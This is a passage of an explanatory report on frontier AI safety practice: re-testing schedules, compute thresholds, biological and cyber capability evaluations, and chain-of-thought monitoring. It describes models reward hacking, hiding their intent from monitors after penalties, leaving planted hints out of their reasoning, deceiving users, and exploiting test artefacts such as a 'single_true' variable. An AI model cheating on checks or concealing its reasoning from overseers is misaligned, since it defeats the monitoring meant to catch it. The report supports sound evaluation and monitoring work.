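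Google's current version, published in April 2026, covers the period between releases in more detail. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. For later versions, it checks for a material change in capability whenever it finishes a post-training run. In this check, Google considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. If the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety, Google runs another full assessment. In the worked example, the end of reinforcement learning would trigger a check even though compute had risen by only a tenth.

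The full assessment relies on early-warning tests, in which Google tries to use suitable scaffolding and inference compute. Google sets an alert threshold far enough below each Critical Capability Level that a test should trigger the alert before a model reaches the level. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, machine-learning research, and misalignment, for which the tracked abilities are stealth and situational awareness. Google can test more often if rapid progress makes its safety margin inadequate.

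These provisions preserve the purpose of the old sixfold interval, but Google no longer gives a number that outsiders could hold it to. A general benchmark may not show that a model has become better at, for example, hiding its actions from a monitor. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges that the real danger is still distant, Google may raise the threshold. That can be reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but raising the threshold repeatedly would leave the company without much warning. Google can also skip the full assessment for low-risk external releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

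Anthropic has moved furthest towards a regular schedule. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with every release. Each report covers all of Anthropic's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Those internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The deadline formally applies to publishing the analysis, but each report must include capability and alignment test results for every model it covers, so the deadline also limits how old the tests can be.

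A fixed interval works well only if progress is steady. Anthropic illustrates the problem in a footnote about measuring the pace of AI research. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. If the pace of progress then doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Over six months, it would triple at the original pace but grow ninefold at the doubled pace, which is more than twice the growth Anthropic's old trigger allowed between tests.

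Anthropic's off-cycle rules should catch at least some of these jumps. The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It does the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, though staff may have been using the model for some time before that determination. The policy also gives no numerical threshold for "significantly", so careful readers could disagree about whether the rule applies.

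OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California and EU law, commits it to deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. OpenAI can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due in less than a month. It may also run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the risks have changed.

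In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

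A rule of that kind would cover the worked example, because reinforcement learning triggers it however little compute the training uses. It would still not cover extra test-time compute after training ends. OpenAI was also still writing the framework that would implement these practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to external release, which gives the company natural points for a review.

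### Compute as a first filter

Lawmakers still use compute thresholds, but theirs are absolute amounts that determine which models a law covers, whereas the companies' multiples determined when to test again. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and TensorFeed notes that the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's legal framework uses the statutory compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

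The legal thresholds also miss compute used at inference, because they count only training compute. They cover less over time, too, as better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, well below California's threshold and barely above the EU's.

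There is still a good case for keeping compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before a training run begins, when no capability test is possible, and an auditor can check the figure against hardware records. Compute also doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried, whereas a company that elicits a model's capabilities poorly can make the model look safely below a capability threshold. And a compute filter spares the developers of thousands of small models from tests that would almost certainly find nothing. These are reasons for a high compute figure to trigger testing, but they don't justify skipping tests because the figure is low when there are other signs that a model has improved. The early triggers were weakest in such cases.

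Perplexity may become another such filter. Pachocki proposes it as a common measure for shared safety standards. Its advantage over raw compute is that it also reflects better pre-training algorithms. But scores are hard to compare between companies that use different data and tokenisation, and the measure leaves out post-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the effect of that omission using reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models built on base models of equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a trigger based on perplexity alone would miss about half of the improvement.

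OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, builds on Pachocki's proposal. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that perplexity would be one of several tests for whether a model has reached a threshold, and that the first check would be on how well people can monitor the model.

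Perplexity may suit that check well. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that models with better perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Anthropic has also published perplexity scores and discussed the measure's disadvantages. But OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would satisfy the check. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

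## How dangerous abilities are measured in models that reason and use tools

To measure a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a developer needs a test result it can compare with a threshold. Developers often tested chatbots by asking them questions and marking the answers, but this became much less useful once models could reason and use tools. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released a model that they could no longer confidently place below their thresholds for biological weapons.

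### One test from start to finish

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The trial went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic began with a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm and how. It was worried about people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, getting significant help to obtain and use such a weapon.
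2. It turned the threat model into a task. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan.
3. It gave one group only the internet. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, and research tools.
4. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model) 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%.
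5. Anthropic divided each average by the internet group's to get the uplift, which was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. By its own analysis, uplift of up to 2.8× kept the risk acceptable and 5× or more created significant additional risk.

Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8× threshold, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That seems right given how imprecise the figures are. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each group's average score. If both averages were off by that much in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 1.3× or as high as 6.3×. The trial also could not have measured an uplift of 5×, the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times that.

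The trial may also overstate the danger. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and Anthropic calls written plans a substantially weaker proxy for carrying out a plan, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill.

Anthropic distinguishes between tests that can rule a dangerous capability out and tests that can rule it in. A model that fails an easy test of a necessary skill probably lacks the capability. The developer learns much less if the model passes, because the skill may not be sufficient. Ruling a capability in requires consistent success on something close to the real task, which usually means an expensive trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were the cheaper kind that can only rule a capability out, so they help only while models keep failing them.

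Tests of dangerous abilities most easily go wrong in elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Testers usually want a "helpful-only" model, a version without the trained refusals, but it isn't always the strongest version. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, the finished models outscored the helpful-only versions.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card, from July 2025, reports that the agent apparently changed while SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, was partway through testing it. The agent had been searching the web and running code at length, but it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the questions SecureBio was using at the time fell below those of the older model o3, so someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent was the weaker system.

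### Saturated questions and leaked answers

GPT-4o failed most of OpenAI's hacking exercises, but they soon became too easy for newer models, so OpenAI rebuilt the set with newer exercises, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. The new set remained useful for about a year. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI has now retired the exercises because recent models have saturated them.

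Biology tests also became saturated, and sooner. Human experts average 22.1% on a set of virology questions written by SecureBio. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, had already scored higher, so Anthropic considered the test saturated. OpenAI found that even GPT-4o scored above the average human on a related set.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the company's multiple-choice questions as saturated. Models score so high on a saturated test that it can no longer rule out dangerous abilities, but high scores do not show that a model is dangerous.

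Tools created a different problem, because a model with a browser can look up the answers. OpenAI regards this as contamination, since the score no longer reflects the model's own reasoning, and leaves browsing out of some comparisons. That is sensible for measuring how well a model reasons, but a malicious user would have the browser. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent's ability to retrieve and combine sources would be the most useful to such a user. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, while o3 had averaged 1.5. On virology questions that o3 usually failed, the agent did no better than o3.

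Models can also find answers in the test environment or in their own memory. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, exactly one of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, but OpenAI didn't tell the model how many would. Some versions of Astra in training worked out the number from a software variable whose name included "single_true". On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. But in one exercise it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did far better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

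### How much a larger budget helps

As the question sets became less useful, testers moved to long tasks that an agent works through with tools. Results on these tasks depend heavily on how many tokens the testers let the model use.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. The researchers gave models ten to a thousand times the usual token budgets on seven difficult benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, hacking and expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per question, while published results typically allow about 64,000. They also let models submit more than one answer and summarise their earlier work when the context window filled up.

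Scores on several of the benchmarks, including the hacking ones, kept rising well past the usual budget of inference compute. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A developer that tests every model at the same small budget may therefore underestimate its newest model by more each year. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over different amounts of inference compute. OpenAI did this for some of Astra's hacking results, plotting them against the number of tokens the model wrote.

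Other testers found that a larger budget often helped little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated different token limits for two unnamed models on hacking exercises. On the tasks these models could solve at all, nearly all the successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and doubling that limit added almost none. One of the models seemed to use all the tokens it was given without getting closer to a solution. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares attack with defence. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, success rose with spending, though unevenly from task to task. On a set of exercises in investigating attacks, the most expensive runs didn't necessarily do best, because the agent had often already missed the crucial clue.

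These findings are compatible because the value of extra compute depends on the model and the task, so a tester can't pick one large compute budget and assume it is enough. Scores that stop rising with more compute don't prove that the model has reached its limit, either. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores can level off because of a time limit or poor handling of long contexts, in which case a malicious user with better software would get further than the testers did.

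### Counting repeated attempts

Repeated attempts raise the chance of success for any model, as they do for OpenAI's pro versions. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task on 5% of independent tries, someone who can try 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one success.

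In practice, attempts are rarely independent. The same model makes every attempt, so if it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will probably lack it every time. Suppose the 5% is an average over many tasks, half of which the model solves 10% of the time and half of which it can't solve at all. With twenty attempts per task, it would solve 88% of the first half and none of the second, or 44% overall. Assuming independence can also underestimate success, because an agent that sees why its last attempt failed may do better on the next one. But outside the laboratory, the owner of a computer system may notice the first failed break-in and block the rest.

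Developers usually run each test several times and count the successes, as OpenAI does in its 12-attempt hacking tests. A model's best attempt can be much better than its typical one. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once but succeeded in 59% of attempts on average.

Whether evaluators should count a model's best attempt depends partly on whether an attacker could recognise it. A hacker knows immediately if a break-in has worked, but someone with 30 different answers to a hard biology question may not know which is correct. On a set of questions about creative biological engineering, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average, on the grounds that an adversary couldn't check the answers.

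For its long virology tasks, however, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts, even though a novice would presumably struggle to pick the best one there too. Such generous scoring is better suited to ruling out a danger than to confirming one.

### Three models that developers could not clear

In the summer of 2025, three developers reached similar conclusions about biological and chemical weapons within about ten weeks of each other:

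| Model | Capability in question | Finding | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Could not rule it out | Stronger protection of the weights, and measures to stop the model assisting with weapons |
| ChatGPT agent (July) | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" | Automated monitoring of all traffic, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks |
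| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Significant help for a poorly resourced actor, with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | Reached the alert threshold, with more study needed on the level itself | Blocking of dangerous answers, usage monitoring, limits on abusive accounts |

The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Besides the planning trial, Anthropic used two long virology tasks, on which a score below 50% would rule the capability out and a score above 80% would rule it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model for three days and noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17, far short of the threshold of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people had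 graded it.

Anthropic said in its report on the new safeguards that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required them. It could, however, rule out a need for the next level, which concerns help for state weapons programmes.

OpenAI had even less evidence that its model had crossed the threshold. On most of its tests, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3, and on troubleshooting published laboratory procedures every model scored below the median expert. OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already on the verge of reaching the threshold, and that later improvements that each looked minor could together push a model past it.

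Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it could considerably speed up people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. They also thought the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced users by months. In the *GPT-5* system card the following month, OpenAI gave the same precautionary reason for treating gpt-5-thinking as High.

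Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests on Deep Think because the model differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5. Experts found that its answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate. Google concluded that the model gave uplift at some stages of some routes to harm but left gaps at others. It put extra safeguards in place before deciding whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level, and argued in an internal safety case that they were adequate.

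None of these companies claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous, but the reason for considering the release safe changed. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, points out that OpenAI was calling a system safe because of its safeguards for the first time; previously, it could say that the model lacked the dangerous capability. A weakness in the safeguards therefore matters much more than it did before.

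### Astra and the Critical threshold for hacking

OpenAI eventually found positive evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent was well below the High threshold and couldn't break into a simulated online shop's network, even with hints. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that by 1 September the company had decided Astra met the Critical threshold.

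A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems in real use, and build working attacks on them at every level of severity, with no human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end, given only a broad goal

OpenAI's security experts tested in a laboratory whether Astra could produce zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about. The targets were a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the problem). The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

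After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that broke out of the browser's protections. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

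The evidence doesn't fit perfectly with a definition that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", because the expert tests that OpenAI has described cover one browser and one operating system. Whether that counts as "many" is a matter of judgement. The test conditions may explain part of the disagreement, since Irregular's environments had no access to the public internet. Still, a model that can break an official browser release in under two days without guidance is close enough to the definition that OpenAI would have struggled to defend the opposite decision.

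OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and paused some training before releasing the model on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions.

OpenAI could reach a firm conclusion about hacking because a computer attack can be tried safely in a laboratory, where it either works or fails. A biological attack can't be tried out, so OpenAI tests for the Critical level in biology with harmless substitute tasks based on unpublished experimental data. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein. Astra scored 0.40, below the provisional threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set the threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing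 one is difficult.

### From test scores to laboratory work

A randomised trial is the closest anyone has come to checking the biology tests against practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without instructions on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

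The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The available models included Opus 4, whose users in Anthropic's trial had written plans 2.5 times as good. The two results measure different things, but they suggest that a good plan is far from enough to make an experiment work. Hong and colleagues propose several reasons. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Two-fifths of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

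There was some evidence that the models helped. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. This difference just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI were more likely to complete 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

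So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better software and more skilled users could change it. But they also supplied the materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on beginners, but a modest effect remains quite likely.

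### Acting before there is proof

Defenders of the 2025 precautions usually argue that the trial doesn't show they were unnecessary, because they never depended on proof of uplift. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, and that starting early gave the company time to develop and test the safeguards. Anthropic later also cited the potential consequences. If the harm is a pandemic, even a small chance that a model makes one more likely can justify a safeguard that has no effect on most users. Waiting for a significant result would also take a long time. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and by then Anthropic and OpenAI had both released more capable models.

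The new approach also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because they have to add safeguards whenever they can't rule the danger out. Previously, a company benefited from weak tests because it could release a model as long as no test had shown it to be dangerous. The new incentive only works if the company is honest about what its tests can rule out, which outsiders can rarely check.

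Precaution also has drawbacks. Safeguards that block dangerous biology also hinder some people working on vaccines, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate security work. It is also unclear what evidence would justify removing them, since a study of 153 people over eight weeks did not settle the matter for one generation of models. The case for precaution is therefore strongest for narrow safeguards with few drawbacks. Holding back a whole model has far greater drawbacks, so it makes sense to look for better evidence quickly, as OpenAI did in the 25 days between its first warning about Astra and its decision.

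## What developers learn from reading a model's reasoning

Tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model can do, but they reveal little about what it is doing on a particular task, or why. The chain of thought can help show both, because a reasoning model often writes down a plan before carrying it out. The o1 card describes OpenAI's first search of this text for deception, and reading it has since become one of the main ways developers supervise agents. The method only works if models write down the reasoning that matters, and in 2026 some of the leading models began to do so less.

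### How one model monitors another

Models write far more reasoning than people could ever read, so developers have a second model read it for them. Suppose an agent's job is to repair a program until a set of failing tests passes. Monitoring it works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes instructions for the monitor, which is usually another language model. The instructions describe signs of misbehaviour, such as changing the tests instead of repairing the program.
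2. The agent does the work and leaves a record of its chain of thought, the commands it ran and the results.
3. The monitor goes through the record and gives it a score for how likely it is that the agent misbehaved.
4. If the score is above a set threshold, the system sends the record to a person, and it may also stop the agent in the meantime.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a guide to monitoring, explains that the same method can catch honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. A monitor can also work from the actions alone, which is cheaper and doesn't require access to the reasoning.

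The developer has to choose the threshold carefully because misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 95% of the bad runs and 1% of the good ones. Reviewers will receive 19 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in six will be real. A higher threshold would save them time but miss more misbehaviour.

### Training against the monitor

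OpenAI published strong evidence for the method in March 2025. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied a reasoning model while it was learning to program. The model earned reward when its code passed a set of tests, and it found ways to pass them without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitored the reasoning model. It caught 95% of the hacks when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the reasoning model's actions and outputs.

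This was encouraging because developers will often have to supervise a new model with an older one they trust more. Reading the agent's reasoning helped the weaker model because the reasoning sometimes contained an explicit plan to cheat.

Baker and colleagues tried penalising the model whenever the monitor caught it cheating. With enough training, the model learned to hide its intent. It still cheated at a high rate, but it no longer wrote that it was doing so, and the monitor stopped detecting it. Hiding the plan avoided the penalty as well as dropping it would have. The researchers therefore advised developers not to train against the chain of thought, even though such training might remove some misbehaviour.

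A reader of *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a forum post about the study, passed on the objection that the hack in the published example was so simple that a model should be able to do it without any reasoning. If so, the reasoning text beside the hack might have little to do with it. This doesn't undermine the 95% figure, because a monitor can use any clue that works, but it does raise the question of whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour that requires no reasoning.

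OpenAI's rule against grading the chain of thought, which it announced with o1, has also proved hard to follow. In 2026 the company disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A model's reasoning can also change even when it isn't graded. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other causes. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer. Rewards for the answer can therefore change the written reasoning too.

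### Planted hints

A month after OpenAI's study, Anthropic published results that looked much worse. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, wanted to know how faithful the chain of thought is. Researchers can't normally check this, because they don't know what really led to an answer. Anthropic got around the problem by planting the cause:

1. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question and noted its answer.
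2. They asked the same question again with a hint that pointed to a different answer. The hint might be a professor's opinion, for example, or an answer key that the model was apparently not supposed to have.
3. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they concluded that it had used the hint.
4. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. More reinforcement learning on correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

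Anthropic also trained models in environments where they could earn reward by exploiting a deliberate flaw. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

OpenAI had reported that a monitor caught 95% of cheating, whereas models rarely admitted to it in Anthropic's tests. This is most likely because the tasks were different. OpenAI's model had to work out how to cheat in a large programming task, which took planning. Anthropic's hints gave the answer away, so the model could use one without writing anything about it.

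#### When a task requires written reasoning

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this explanation more directly in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They made the misbehaviour difficult enough that the models had to write out the steps to manage it. The written reasoning then revealed much more about what the models were doing, and the models needed considerable help from the researchers to conceal it.

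A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next piece of text. For a long calculation or complicated plan, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. If a harmful plan is complicated enough to need this, at least part of it should appear in the text.

The hint experiments are therefore better evidence about small influences on an answer than about elaborate schemes. This is fairly reassuring about catastrophic risks, since breaking into a well-protected network would take a lot of planning. It is less reassuring about subtler problems, because a model may not need to write anything down to slightly favour its developer's products or to give worse answers to people it has been told to dislike.

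The argument has gaps even for hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports the finding in its title and proposes replacing the distinction between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with several levels of necessity. It also distinguishes the steps a model took from its reasons for giving an answer. A model may need to write out its steps without needing to write out its reasons. For instance, an agent could write out its whole plan for a file transfer without stating whom the transfer is for.

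### The 2025 position paper

By the summer of 2025, researchers had good evidence that reading the chain of thought was useful and that developers could easily ruin it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), published on 15 July, called it "a new and fragile opportunity". Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute helped write the paper, and people at competing companies rarely sign a joint statement about how to train models.

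The 2025 paper "Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons to expect monitoring to work. Models need to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to. The second is only a habit, so it could disappear at any time. The first would weaken if models could do more work internally, for example because a developer adopted a design that reasons in numbers rather than words. The paper also warns about training that rewards reasoning for how it looks, and about very long reinforcement learning, which might make the text drift from ordinary language.

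The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider the effect on monitorability when they decide how to train a model. It also recommended using other safeguards alongside monitoring, because monitoring a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour. These recommendations weren't binding, and the paper didn't set a minimum level of monitorability or say what a company should do if a valuable new training method made its models harder to monitor.

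#### Deception in ordinary use

OpenAI's GPT-5 card followed three weeks later. In it, OpenAI described a commitment to keep its models' reasoning as monitorable as possible. It also used that reasoning to estimate how often the models deceive people in ordinary conversations, counting an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

The published rates, 4.8% of responses for o3 and 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking, come from an imperfect monitor. Since 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases, a rough correction is:

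share of responses that are deceptive ≈ share flagged × 0.81 / 0.84

Correcting for the monitor's errors gives deception rates of about 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. In 1,000 responses from gpt-5-thinking, the monitor would flag 21, of which about 17 would be deceptive, and it would miss about 3 other deceptive responses. The false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out, so the published rates are reasonable estimates if the monitor is as accurate on real conversations as it was on OpenAI's test set.

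OpenAI also sorted the flagged responses by type. gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 in every category except one, in which the model decided not to cite sources despite instructions to do so. In many of those cases, there were no relevant sources to cite. A single overall rate combines these trivial failures with serious ones. OpenAI pointed out that models with less readable reasoning might deceive people just as often, but their deception would be much harder to study.

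Outside testers also compare a model's reasoning with its answers when a developer gives them access to the reasoning. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was significantly more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading relative to its reasoning. Testers would have had difficulty discovering this from the outputs alone.

Most outsiders can't see a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI still gave its customers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic's settings varied by model, and its Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. A hospital or bank that runs its own agents on these models would therefore depend largely on the developer's monitoring.

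#### How to score monitorability

A deception rate doesn't measure monitorability itself. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI published a method that does. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, assembled 13 tests of three types:

| Type of test | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether something influenced the answer | A hint planted in a hard science question |
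| Process | Which steps the model took | The theorems it used to solve a problem |
| Outcome-property | Whether the output has a certain property | A claim to have finished a task that lacked essential information |

In a typical test, the monitor reads the chain of thought without seeing the final answer. Its score is called g-mean², and it combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone:

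g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

In its summary *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI reported that most leading models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading a model's reasoning worked substantially better than watching only its actions and outputs, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. The researchers could also make a model easier to monitor by asking it follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning behind its answers.

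One finding is that a smaller model that reasons for a long time can match a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more inference compute. A company that took the position paper seriously might use the extra compute for its riskiest agents, such as those with access to the company's own code.

OpenAI promised to report these results for future models and to add them for some earlier ones. The results it added to the GPT-5 card showed that GPT-5 Thinking was more monitorable than o3. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets so that others could run the tests (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests also using such scores to decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind.

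Most of the tests behind these scores measure how much a model reveals when it has no particular reason to hide anything. OpenAI separately tested controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, to get some idea of what would happen if the model did have a reason. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented low controllability as reassuring. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on the control task and the monitorability test. A low controllability score is therefore only weak evidence that a monitor will work.

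### Models that write down less

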